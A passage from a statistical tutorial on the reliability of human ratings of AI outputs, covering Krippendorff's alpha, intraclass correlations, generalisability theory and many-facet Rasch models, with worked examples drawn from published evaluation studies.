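Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement, but it pools all the raters' scores to calculate the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with categories or numbers. If disagreement is measured by squared differences between scores, the four outputs have an observed disagreement of 3 and an expected disagreement of 3.27, so alpha is 0.08. This is close to the one-way ICC of 0.10 because both coefficients treat raters as interchangeable and count differences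 in their severity as error.

Alpha is a good choice when many raters each score some of the outputs, especially if they sort the outputs into categories. It isn't appropriate for comparing people with AI judges. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Correlation* (2024) that alpha measures reliability only if the raters are interchangeable and follow the same instructions, and nobody knows the correct answers in advance. People and an AI judge are not interchangeable when the human scores serve as the standard.

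### How 96% agreement can give an alpha of 0.1

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) studied how often chatbots behave as if they were human. To check the study's automated judges, 37 professional raters looked for 13 behaviours in a sample of 924 exchanges. Three raters answered yes or no for each behaviour.

Raters agreed 95.57% of the time about explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user. This was the highest agreement for any behaviour, yet its alpha, 0.101, was the lowest. The first two columns of figures below are the published results for this behaviour and two others. The last two are estimates derived from the formula for alpha.

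| Behaviour | Agreement | Alpha | Agreement expected by chance | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a relationship with the user | 95.57% | 0.101 | 95.1% | about 2.5% |
| Claim to a personal history | 87.45% | 0.616 | 67.3% | about 21% |
| Empathy | 55.57% | 0.111 | 50.0% | about half |

Raters rarely reported a reference to a relationship, so when they agreed, it was nearly always that there was none. When one rater did report such a reference, another rater looking at the same exchange agreed only about one time in eight. When one rater reported a claim to a personal history, another agreed about seven times in ten.

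Ibrahim and colleagues explain that alpha can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. But that doesn't make the low alpha misleading. If the ratings are meant to find the exchanges in which a chatbot claims a relationship, these raters did badly. We can't tell whether the definition was unclear or the sample had too few clear examples. Testing the raters on more exchanges that contain such claims would help settle this. The researchers had already included extra examples of rare behaviours, but apparently not enough of this one.

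Empathy has almost the same alpha for a different reason. Raters saw it in about half of the exchanges but could not agree on which ones, so a clearer definition might help, but adding more examples of empathy would not.

A different assumption about chance would have made the relationship ratings look excellent. Randolph's kappa, which Elangovan and colleagues describe, assumes that raters who guess choose every option equally often, so chance agreement on a yes/no question is always 50%. It would give references to a relationship a coefficient of (0.9557 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.91. The assumption would be hard to defend here, since raters who know that a behaviour is rare won't say "yes" half of the time when they are unsure.

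### Agreeing on order but not on level

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared an AI system with human hearing specialists in 58 simulated cases. The AI and a person each conducted one consultation per case. Two raters from a group of four audiologists scored each consultation on a 21-item form, without knowing whether the AI or a person had conducted it. The table shows each rater's average overall score out of 5, counting only cases in which that rater scored both consultations.

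| Rater | AI consultations | Human consultations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4.81 | 3.62 | 1.19 |
| R2 | 4.01 | 3.37 | 0.64 |
| R3 | 4.77 | 2.43 | 2.34 |
| R4 | 3.74 | 2.37 | 1.38 |

Some raters were much harsher than others. R1 scored the human consultations almost as highly as R4 scored the AI's. But they agreed about which was better: in 107 of 115 comparisons between the same rater's scores for the same case, the AI scored higher. Correlations between pairs of raters, which ignore differences in severity, ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 for the overall score. ICC(2,1), which counts those differences as disagreement, was 0.57 for a single rater, and the ICC for the average of two raters was 0.73.

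Severity was probably not the only reason for the lower ICC. R3 scored the AI and the human specialists more than three times as far apart as R2 did. Differences in how widely raters spread their scores lower an ICC, even in its consistency form, but don't affect a correlation. Some of the difference may also have come from the cases, because R3 rated only Chinese consultations and the others rated both Chinese and English ones.

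The form's seven yes/no items mostly had very low coefficients, with a median of 0.19, compared with 0.45 for the graded items. On one yes/no item, whether the follow-up plan was appropriate, pairs of raters agreed between 83% and 100% of the time, but the ICC was 0.33 because, as with the references to relationships, there were few failures to detect. Nearly every AI consultation and most of the human ones passed.

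### Why a coefficient belongs to a sample

The ICC of 0.73 comes from a mixture of AI and human consultations, and the AI consultations scored much higher. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between the two groups accounts for about 60% of the variance in the consultations' scores. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects how easily raters could tell a typical AI consultation from a typical human one. The same raters would probably be less reliable when comparing two versions of the AI.

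Changing one output in the table of four shows the effect. Suppose output 4 had been three points better, on a scale long enough to record it, so that the raters gave it 8, 8 and 5 instead of 5, 5 and 2. Their severities and errors stay the same, but ICC(3,1) rises from 0.40 to 0.88. If output 4 had instead been a point worse and output 1 a point better, all four outputs would average 3. The estimated variance between outputs would then be negative, which researchers normally report as a reliability of zero.

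If the outputs' true qualities were half as far apart, the variance between them would fall to a quarter of its size. In the original table, it would drop from 0.444 to 0.111, and ICC(3,1) would fall from 0.40 to 0.14. Raters may partly compensate by stretching the scale, as the listeners in Cooper and Yamagishi's experiment did, or the noise may shrink too, as it did in the psychiatric study of work disability. Researchers can't count on either, which is another reason to run the pilot on outputs like those in the main study.

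A high coefficient can also depend on easy cases. Elangovan and colleagues looked at about 10,000 pairs of sentences for which five people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Alpha was 0.70 overall, 0.39 for the quarter of pairs on which four of the five people agreed, and 0.04 for pairs with less agreement. Sorting the pairs by agreement guarantees some drop, but the results still show how much the overall figure depended on the 58% of pairs on which everybody agreed.

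The standard error of measurement is a useful companion to the ICC because it depends less on the sample. It is the typical size of the error in a score, in scale points:

standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

When only the order of the outputs matters, the standard error of measurement for one rater's scores in the original table is the square root of the residual variance, √0.667 = 0.82 points. It stays at 0.82 when output 4 improves by three points, although the ICC more than doubles. The standard error for the average of three raters is 0.47 points, so a difference of half a point between two outputs could easily be noise.

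### What "poor" and "good" mean

Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 "poor", 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate", 0.75 to 0.9 "good" and anything higher "excellent". Cicchetti's labels, also common, are more generous. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, lists them as "fair" from 0.40, "good" from 0.60 and "excellent" from 0.75. An ICC of 0.73 is "substantial" in *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, a review of advice on treating vasculitis. The audiology raters' 0.73 is moderate, good or substantial, depending on whose labels we use. The four ICCs from the table of three raters range from "poor" to "good" by Cicchetti's labels, although they all describe the same twelve scores.

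The labels also don't depend on what the scores are used for. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* (Ispir, Aslan and Akay, 2026), three dentists scored 132 answers, made up of four chatbots' responses to the same 33 questions. The ICC for the average of the three dentists' scores was 0.349 for overall quality and 0.486 for clinical accuracy, both "poor" by Koo and Li's standards. Even so, the scores showed statistically significant differences between the chatbots on both measures.

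This is possible because averages over many questions can separate chatbots even when scores for single answers are noisy, as in Steen and Markert's study of summaries. The dentists' ICCs also counted differences in severity as error, although these were harmless here because all three dentists scored every answer. A consistency coefficient would have been more relevant to the comparison, and probably higher. However, a significant difference doesn't show that three other dentists would rank the chatbots in the same order. To find out, researchers need an analysis with more than one source of error, so that they can separate the dentists' preferences among chatbots from their disagreements about single answers.

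Koo and Li say that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and that a low ICC may simply mean the sample varied too little. Checking whether the standard error is small compared with the differences the study needs to detect is better than relying on any fixed cut-off.

### What to report

Any coefficient needs a confidence interval, which shows how much it might have differed with another sample. For the table of four outputs, the 95% interval for ICC(3,1) runs from −0.22 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether the raters agree. Koo and Li recommend using at least 30 varied outputs and three raters in a reliability study, and applying their labels to the whole interval instead of the single estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 is "good" to "excellent".

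Ispir and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 132 answers while keeping the same three dentists. The intervals therefore account for the choice of answers but not the choice of dentists, and three dentists provide little evidence of how much dentists in general differ in severity.

Researchers should also state which form of the ICC they used, what software calculated it, how many raters scored each output, and how they chose the outputs. Readers need the standard deviation of the outputs' average scores and the share of outputs at each score to tell whether a low coefficient comes from inconsistent raters or from similar outputs. For yes/no questions, readers need the share of "yes" answers.

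For a pilot in which five raters score the same 20 outputs, a report might read: "We chose the outputs at random from those planned for the main study. The consistency of a single rater's scores, ICC(C,1), was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.64), with a standard error of measurement of 0.98 points. We estimate that the average of three raters would have a reliability of 0.67 (0.43 to 0.84). After we removed rating noise, the standard deviation of quality between outputs was about 0.8 points." By Koo and Li's labels, the reliability of the three-rater average could be anything from poor to good.

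## Separating differences between outputs from rater noise

An ICC can't show whether other dentists, rating answers to other questions, would rank the four chatbots in Ispir and colleagues' study in the same order. It doesn't separate differences between chatbots from differences between questions. It also doesn't separate a dentist's general preference for one chatbot from disagreements about individual answers.

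Generalisability theory separates differences between outputs from rater noise. Its standard references are the 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues and Brennan's 2001 textbook. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that draws on both books, describes the theory's aim as finding out how far a score obtained under one set of conditions generalises to other conditions the researcher would have accepted just as readily.

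### Facets and designs

A facet is a source of variation in the measuring procedure, such as raters or prompts. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), teaching material from NCME, an American association of testing specialists, gives an example in which 100 people each write four texts in response to four prompts, and two raters score every text. The prompts and raters are facets, but the people are not, because they are the object of measurement.

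Researchers have to decide which other prompts and raters they would accept in place of the ones they used. This wider set is called the "universe of admissible observations". For a study of answers about spinal surgery, it might be all the questions patients commonly ask and all qualified neurosurgeons.

In a crossed design, every rater scores every model's answer to every prompt. In a nested design, each prompt might have its own raters. Nesting saves work but makes some sources of variation in the scores impossible to separate. If Ann scores only the answers to prompt 1, you can't tell from her scores whether she is harsh in general or only about that prompt.

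A study that estimates how much each source contributes is a generalisability study, or G study. The contributions are called variance components.

### The seven parts of a score

Suppose several models answer the same prompts, and every rater scores every answer once from 1 to 7. We can write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + prompt + rater + model×prompt + model×rater + prompt×rater + residual

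Everything after the overall average varies, so there are seven variance components. The table gives an invented set of results.

| Source | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models give better answers on average | 0.10 | 4% |
| Prompt | Some prompts get better answers from all the models | 0.40 | 16% |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher than others | 0.30 | 12% |
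| Model×prompt | A model does unusually well or badly on a particular prompt | 0.60 | 24% |
| Model×rater | A rater likes one model's answers more than other raters do, whatever the prompt | 0.05 | 2% |
| Prompt×rater | A rater is unusually harsh or lenient about every answer to one prompt | 0.15 | 6% |
| Residual | A rater's reaction to one particular answer, and random error | 0.90 | 36% |
| Total | | 2.50 | 100% |

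The "×" marks an interaction, which is the variation that remains after we account for each source separately. A rater who likes short answers may score the model with the shortest answers higher on every prompt, which is a model×rater interaction. A rater who thinks any answer about ibuprofen must mention kidneys may mark down all the models on an ibuprofen prompt, which is a prompt×rater interaction.

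To see how well the instrument separates prompt-response pairs, we add the variance components that belong to the pair, which are model, prompt and model×prompt. They total 1.10, or 44% of the variance. A pair's quality typically differs from the average by about 1.05 points (the square root of 1.10), slightly more than the residual's typical size of 0.95 points. The scores would be fairly useful for finding the worst answers in a large collection.

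When comparing models, only the model component is signal, and it makes up 4% of the variance. A typical model scores about 0.32 points above or below the average. The model×prompt component of the variance is six times as large as the model component, so which model looks best depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

The prompt component counts as signal only when researchers compare answers to different prompts. If they want to pick the best answer to one prompt, the signal is the sum of the model and model×prompt components, which is 0.70.

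### Estimating the components

The older estimation method uses mean squares, calculated as for the ICC, but there are now seven of them. Suppose the invented study had four models, thirty prompts and three raters, so each model's average is based on 90 scores.

The next table shows what we expect four of the mean squares to contain. The mean square for models includes two interactions as well as the residual, because these also push the models' averages apart.

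| Mean square | Expected contents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model×prompt | 0.90 + 3 raters × 0.60 | 2.70 |
| Model×rater | 0.90 + 30 prompts × 0.05 | 2.40 |
| Model | 0.90 + 3 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.05 + 90 × 0.10 | 13.20 |

In a real study we know the mean squares and work backwards. The model×prompt variance is (2.70 − 0.90)/3 = 0.60, and the model×rater variance is (2.40 − 0.90)/30 = 0.05. For the model variance, we start with 13.20 and subtract the two interaction mean squares. This removes the residual twice, so we add it back once:

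model variance = (13.20 − 2.70 − 2.40 + 0.90) / 90 = 0.10

As with the ICC, the subtraction can give a negative estimate, which could easily happen with only four models. If researchers repeatedly drew four models at random from a population with a true model variance of 0.10, about 95% of their estimates would fall between −0.04 and 0.41. When researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, the zero means only that they could not detect the component, which may still exist.

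The newer method is to fit a mixed model, which means finding the variances that best explain the scores. Its main advantage is that it can handle missing scores. In Kishore's simulated data, it gave the same variance components as mean squares to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the scores at random changed no component by more than 0.001. The variances are harder to estimate when each rater scores only a fifth of the answers, and the raters still need enough answers in common. Most mixed-model software doesn't allow negative variances and reports zero instead.

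Neither method can split the residual when each rater scores each answer only once. Suppose Ann gives an answer two points less than the other six parts of the sum would predict. She may dislike something about the answer and would mark it down again next week, or she may have misread it. To find out, the researchers would have to ask her to score it again, preferably after she has forgotten her first score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of automated judges, collected three runs of every combination of model, item and judge for this reason.

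The model×prompt component is similarly ambiguous. AI models often answer the same prompt differently each time, variation that Stanford AIMS Lab calls sampling stochasticity. If a study collects one answer per prompt, a model that appears to be bad at questions about back pain may just have produced one bad answer. Collecting several answers to each prompt would separate a lasting weakness from chance variation.

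### Errors in order and errors in level

Researchers rarely compare models on single scores. Suppose they average each model's scores over the thirty prompts and three raters, and subtract one model's average from another's. Both models had the same prompts and raters, so the prompt, rater and prompt×rater parts cancel. The noise that remains comes from the parts that involve the model, and its variance in each model's average is the relative error variance:

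relative error variance = model×prompt / 30 + model×rater / 3 + residual / 90
= 0.020 + 0.017 + 0.010 = 0.047

We divide each component by the number of separate values in the average. A model's average includes thirty model×prompt effects and ninety residuals, but only three model×rater effects, because a rater's liking for a model carries over from prompt to prompt. Adding prompts therefore does not reduce the model×rater part of the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* argues that adding items, a common response to noisy evaluations, does not help with this kind of error.

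The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in the averages that would carry over to other prompts and raters of the same kind:

generalisability coefficient = model variance / (model variance + relative error variance)
= 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.047) = 0.68

We can do the same for pairs, where raters are the only facet. The signal is 1.10, and the error in one rater's scores (model×rater plus prompt×rater plus the residual) is also 1.10. The coefficient is 0.50 for one rater and 0.75 for the average of three. So we can tell answers apart better with three ratings each than we can tell models apart with ninety ratings each.

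When the level of the scores matters, nothing cancels, so the absolute error variance includes three more terms:

absolute error variance = 0.047 + prompt / 30 + rater / 3 + prompt×rater / 90
= 0.047 + 0.013 + 0.100 + 0.002 = 0.162

Replacing the relative error variance with the absolute error variance gives what Kishore and others call the dependability coefficient, here 0.10/(0.10 + 0.162) = 0.38. The standard error of a model's average is 0.22 scale points for comparing models and 0.40 for judging their level. Most of the increase comes from differences in rater severity, because three raters are too few for harsh and lenient ones to balance out.

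If each model had its own three raters, the rater component would no longer cancel out when the models are compared, and the generalisability coefficient would fall from 0.68 to 0.40 with the same number of ratings.

### What studies of AI outputs have found

The three studies below report human ratings of AI outputs. None estimated all seven components, but they give some idea of which are large.

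*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used mixed models to re-analyse six large sets of ratings of machine-written text, from tasks such as summarisation and translation. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They then chose two sets of values, one to represent noisy data and one to represent cleaner data. They reported standard deviations, which have to be squared before we can compare them as shares of the variance:

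| Source | Cleaner data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | under 1% | under 1% |
| Item | under 1% | 2% |
| Model×rater | 4% | 12% |
| Model×item | 38% | 19% |
| Residual | 58% | 67% |

The residual is the largest source of variance in both columns, partly because it includes the item×rater interaction, which the researchers did not estimate separately. Model×item is the next largest, as in the invented study. But model×rater has a much larger share in the noisy data than the 2% it had in the invented study, so raters differed considerably in which models they preferred.

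The table has no row for models because the researchers treated the difference between models as a fixed quantity instead of a variance. They describe a difference of 0.05 between two models as small. That difference would be 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and would add only about 1% to the variance, so the invented study's 4% is not especially pessimistic.

Raters can still differ in severity despite their tiny shares. The estimated standard deviation of severity was zero in three of the six datasets, but between 0.07 and 0.11 in the others, or roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. All the systems date from 2020 or earlier, so newer ones may produce a different pattern.

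Severity was a much bigger problem in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which 79 researchers reviewed research ideas written by an AI system or by human experts. For the overall score, the variance was 1.07 between reviewers and 0.26 between ideas. For novelty, it was 0.80 between reviewers and 0.41 between ideas. The variance between ideas excludes the average difference between AI and human ideas, so it reflects how well the scores could separate ideas from the same source.

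Each reviewer read only a few of the ideas, so a good idea could easily get a low score because it went to a harsh reviewer. The mixed model adjusted for this when comparing the two sources. With this adjustment, AI ideas scored 0.76 points higher for novelty, which was statistically significant, but only 0.14 points higher overall, which was not. The results don't include a residual variance, so we can't calculate how reliable a reviewer's scores were.

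A high share of variance for "cases" can be hard to interpret. In *Orthodontic Biomechanical Reasoning with Multimodal Language Models* (2025), experts scored five AI models' answers about orthodontic treatment. Differences between cases accounted for about 78% of the variance, and differences between the experts for only 2%. "Case" probably means each scored answer, since the 78% is close to the ICCs of 0.79 to 0.80. If so, it corresponds to the 44% for pairs in the invented study, not to the 4% for models. Some of the 78% must have come from the models, because GPT-o3 scored significantly higher than the other four and Grok significantly lower. The rest could have arisen because some orthodontic cases were harder than others, or because different models did well on different cases.

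### All seven components in an essay study

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a full set of variance components for human raters from a language exam. Thirty American college students of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and replied to two emails. Two trained raters gave every text an overall score from 0 to 6. Here the students correspond to models and the texts to prompt-response pairs.

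| Source | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 |
| Prompt | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Student×prompt | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Student×rater | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Prompt×rater | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 |
| Total | 0.687 | 1.146 |

These raters were much more consistent than the ones in the invented study. The residual is 10% of the variance for stories and 8% for emails. Differences between texts account for 68% and 79%, and differences between students for 42% and 44%. Figures from a study of AI outputs are unlikely to be this good, because students in a language class probably differ more than leading AI models do, and these raters were applying an established exam's scoring guidelines.

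Agreement between raters can be misleading, as the emails show. For one rater and one prompt, the generalisability coefficient is the student variance divided by the sum of the student variance and the three components that could change the students' order. It is 0.57 for stories and 0.53 for emails, so stories are slightly better for ranking students.

If we only care how well students did on these particular prompts, we can treat the prompts as fixed, and student×prompt counts as signal. The coefficients then rise to 0.75 for stories and 0.85 for emails, so emails now look better. Song, Lee and Jiao explain that the usual correlation between two raters' scores on the same prompt is a coefficient of this kind. Researchers who relied on it would choose the emails, even though students who replied well to one email often did less well on the other.

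The same choice affects comparisons of AI models. In the invented study, treating the thirty prompts as fixed would raise the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.82. The higher figure would be appropriate if the prompts covered everything the models would ever have to do. If they are only examples of what users might ask, 0.68 is the relevant figure.

The raters also scored three narrower qualities, including whether the student had completed the task. The guidelines for task completion are quite concrete, as a story had to cover all four pictures to earn the top score. The variance in rater severity on this quality was 0.000 for stories and 0.017 for emails, compared with more than 0.09 for the overall scores, as we would expect if concrete criteria give raters a common standard. But the student×rater variance was slightly higher than for the overall scores, at 0.080 for stories and 0.066 for emails,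 so the raters still disagreed about which students had done better. With only two raters, this is weak evidence either way.

### How far to trust the components

A variance that comes from a handful of raters is very imprecise. Even if nothing except severity affected the raters' averages, the 95% confidence interval for its variance would depend on the number of raters as follows:

| Raters | Lower limit | Upper limit |
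|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 times the estimate | about 1,000 times the estimate |
| 3 | 0.3 times | 40 times |
| 5 | 0.4 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.5 times | 3 times |

Kishore's simulation, which used three AI models as raters, shows the same problem. The variance in severity between raters was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The variance between the 120 responses was 1.089, with a much narrower interval from 0.845 to 1.456.

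A small number of models causes the same difficulty, and the model component matters most for comparing models. Researchers who care only about the four models in their study can estimate the differences between them directly, without treating them as a sample from a larger population. They still need the interactions and the residual to calculate the error. It is sensible to report an interval for each component and to recalculate the generalisability coefficient using the less favourable values in those intervals.

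The theory also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for a scale with at least five points and roughly even spacing. A ceiling effect can still distort the results. Suppose a strict rater gives two answers a 5 and a 7 on a seven-point scale. A rater who is one point more lenient would give them a 6 and an 8, but has to stop at 7. The lenient rater therefore records a gap of one point instead of two, even though both raters see the same difference. The analysis treats this as a disagreement about the answers and adds it to the interactions or the residual. When many scores are at the top or bottom, Kishore recommends checking the results against a mixed model that uses only the order of the scores.

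A bias that all the raters share counts as signal. Kishore made the simulated AI raters reward long responses more than the simulated human raters did. This preference helped raise the variance between responses to 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the human raters, which made the AI raters' scores look more reliable. Kishore could detect the bias only by checking whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with response length. Researchers who use human raters can test for the same bias by adding irrelevant sentences to some answers and seeing whether their scores rise.

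Finally, each component is an average over everyone in the study. A residual of 0.90 could mean that all the raters are moderately inconsistent, or that most are careful and one is clicking almost at random. Researchers also need to examine the raters one by one, because the first problem would call for a clearer question and the second for a replacement rater.

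## Modelling raters and categories with item response models

Variance components describe raters as a group, and they treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Item response models estimate how severe each rater is and where each step on the scale falls. Exam researchers developed these models to compare people who had answered different questions or faced different examiners. For raters, they most often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of a model by the mathematician Georg Rasch.

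### Building the many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. Even odds are 0 logits, and odds of about 2.7 to 1 are 1 logit. The four terms on the right are also in logits:

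- **Quality** belongs to the output.
- **Difficulty** belongs to the question. If raters give high scores for clarity more readily than for completeness, completeness has the higher difficulty.
- **Severity** belongs to the rater.
- **Threshold k** belongs to a step on the scale. It is the quality at which scores k and k − 1 are equally likely, for a question and a rater at zero.

Suppose an output has a quality of 0.5, and raters answer one question with a difficulty of 0 on a four-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, quality minus severity is 1.0. Subtracting each threshold gives 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5 logits, so a 2 is 12.2 times as likely as a 1, a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 2, and a 4 is 0.6 times as likely as a 3. The next table gives the corresponding probabilities for this rater and for a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5.

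| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 3.09 |
| Harsh (+0.5) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 2.50 |

The raters' severities are one logit apart, which puts their expected scores 0.59 points apart here. For an excellent output with a quality of 3.5, their expected scores are 3.92 and 3.80, only 0.12 points apart, because the lenient rater's score is already near the top of the scale. Generalisability theory would treat this narrowing as disagreement about the outputs, but the Rasch model predicts it.

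In a real study, researchers know only the scores, and software finds the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make those scores most likely. This requires a linked design. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* points out that the effects must also be additive, so a rater has to be equally harsh about every output and at every step. Some raters are harsh only about one step, such as the one between fail and pass. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found that this kind of severity affected who passed in simulated and real exam data.

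If every rater scores every output on every question, a Rasch model ranks the outputs in the same order as their total scores, because in such a model the total contains all the available information about quality. The model can still reveal problems with raters or categories, but it can't improve the ranking, although it can when different raters score different outputs.

### Finding raters who don't fit

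Fit statistics compare a rater's scores with the model's predictions. For each score, researchers square the difference between the observed and expected scores, then divide by the variance the model predicts. The result should average about 1. If the harsh rater in the example gives the output a 4 instead of the expected 2.5, the squared difference is 2.25. Dividing that by the predicted variance of 0.61 gives 3.7.

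Outfit is the simple average of these results. Infit gives more weight to scores with a larger predicted variance, which makes it less sensitive to a single unexpected score on a very good or very bad output. Suppose the harsh rater scores nineteen average outputs with exactly the expected amount of inconsistency, then gives a 2 to the excellent output, whose expected score was about 3.8. That one score raises the rater's outfit to 1.86 but infit to only 1.26.

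A common rule of thumb is to check raters whose infit or outfit is below 0.5 or above 1.5. High values suggest that a rater is erratic or has misunderstood the question. Low values mean the scores are more predictable than they should be, perhaps because the rater gives the same score to every question about an output.

### How many levels of quality can the scores separate?

Separation is the standard deviation of the outputs' true qualities divided by the typical error in measuring them. It can be calculated from reliability:

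separation = √(reliability / (1 − reliability))

Separation is the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a reliability of 0.80 gives a separation of √(0.8/0.2) = 2. To estimate how many levels of quality the scores can distinguish, researchers usually multiply separation by 4, add 1 and divide by 3. A separation of 2 gives three levels, which we could call poor, average and good. The formula counts levels whose centres are three standard errors apart.

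*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. With these 32 scores per summary, the reliability was 0.859, which means a separation of about 2.5 and between three and four distinguishable levels.

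Even this may be too optimistic, because the model treats a rater's four scores for a summary as independent evidence. If a halo effect raises or lowers all four together, they contain less information than four independent scores would. Robitzsch and Steinfeld (2018), in *Item response models for human ratings*, measured this effect in an essay exam where ten raters scored 209 students on three criteria. When their analysis ignored each rater's general impression of an essay, the variance it attributed to the students rose from 0.28 to 0.32, making the scores look more reliable than they were.

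High separation also doesn't show that the raters measured the right thing. Cong and colleagues compared the human quality estimates with those from seven AI judges. The correlation was 0.41 when the human estimates came from all eight raters, and 0.69 when they came from only the three experts. The crowdworkers may have added noise or applied different standards from the experts. The higher correlation doesn't prove that the experts were right, because AI judges can also be wrong.

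Separation is an average over all the outputs, but precision varies along the scale. The information one rating provides about quality equals the variance the model predicts for that rating. For the harsh rater, this is 0.61 for the average output and 0.18 for the excellent one, so measuring the excellent output equally precisely would take about three and a half times as many ratings. With eight raters like this one, the standard error would be 0.45 logits for the average output and 0.84 for the excellent one. If a study is meant to tell very good outputs apart, a more demanding top anchor would raise the highest threshold and provide more information about those outputs.

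### Do the categories work?

Linacre's *Guidelines for Rating Scales and Andrich Thresholds*, a 1997 research note that became a journal article in 2002, lists eight checks for a rating scale's categories.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each category has at least 10 scores | A threshold depends on the ratio of two neighbouring counts, so small counts make it unstable |
| The counts form a regular pattern, such as a single peak | Jagged counts suggest that raters are skipping numbers |
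| The average quality of the outputs rises from each category to the next | Better outputs should get higher scores |
| The outfit of each category is below 2.0 | A higher value means that raters often used the category unexpectedly |
| The thresholds rise | Each category is then the likeliest score for some level of quality |
| The average quality in each category is close to what the model predicts | Readers can then infer quality from a score, and the reverse |
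| Neighbouring thresholds are at least 1.4 logits apart | The scale then works like a series of yes/no hurdles |
| Neighbouring thresholds are less than 5 logits apart | A very wide category hides differences between the outputs in it |

Linacre stresses that not all of these guidelines apply to every study. A three-point scale with thresholds at −3 and 3 illustrates the last one. A single rating on this scale provides 0.25 units of information about an output at either threshold, but only 0.09 about an output halfway between them.

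Linacre's example is 105 creativity ratings on a nine-point scale, taken from a 1954 textbook. Raters gave 25 scores of 3, 31 of 5 and 21 of 7, but only 8 of 4 and 6 of 6. People who got a 6 were less creative on average than those who got a 5, and category 6 had an outfit of 4.1. The effective number of categories, calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares, was about five. Most raters seem to have treated the scale as a five-point one made up of the odd numbers.

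When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the thresholds are "disordered". Researchers disagree about what this means. *Investigating the Functioning of Rating Scales With Rasch Models* treats the order of the thresholds as a test of whether higher categories reflect higher quality. Linacre argues that disordered thresholds don't mean the categories are in the wrong order, because a category covering only a narrow range of quality can also produce them. *Category Ordering and their Utility* gives an example in which the average measure rises steadily over five categories, from −0.7 to 0.3, while the thresholds are 0.2, −0.9, 0.9 and −0.2. The second and fourth categories are chosen less often than their neighbours.

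Linacre's interpretation follows from the formula. If raters rarely give a 4, the odds of a 4 against a 3 are low, which raises the threshold for a 4. The odds of a 5 against a 4 are high, which lowers the threshold for a 5. The thresholds can therefore be disordered even if every 4 goes to an output of the right quality. Disordered thresholds show that a category is never the most likely score, so it is worth checking whether raters understand or need it. The average quality of the outputs in each category is a better guide to whether the categories are in the wrong order.

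The usual remedy is to merge a little-used category with its neighbour. Merging loses information if raters were using the category properly, and it can't show how they would use a scale that had fewer options from the start. Colvin and Gorgun's *Collapsing Scale Categories* examines whether scores merged from nine points to five are comparable with scores from a real five-point scale. In a school survey summarised on Linacre's page, researchers found that four categories described pupils' answers on a ten-point scale better than ten did. They then gave a real four-point scale to 668 other pupils, who used it much as expected. For AI outputs, the safest course is to repeat the pilot with the shorter scale.

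### How centrality changes the thresholds

So far, all raters have shared the same thresholds. The model can also give each rater their own, which can reveal centrality. A rater who keeps to the middle of the scale gives the top score only to exceptionally good outputs and the bottom score only to exceptionally bad ones. This spreads the rater's thresholds further apart, with the highest moving up and the lowest moving down.

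Suppose one rater has thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5 and another has −3, 0 and 3, both with a severity of 0. A good output with a quality of 1.5 has a 45% chance of a 4 from the first rater and a 15% chance from the second. The first rater's expected scores for this output and a bad one with a quality of −1.5 differ by 1.68 points, while the second rater's differ by 0.99.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe this relationship in two contradictory ways. They write that raters who avoid the high and low categories have thresholds closer together, but also that widely spread thresholds (a large standard deviation) indicate centrality. The calculation above and Eckes and Jin's explanation both support the second statement.

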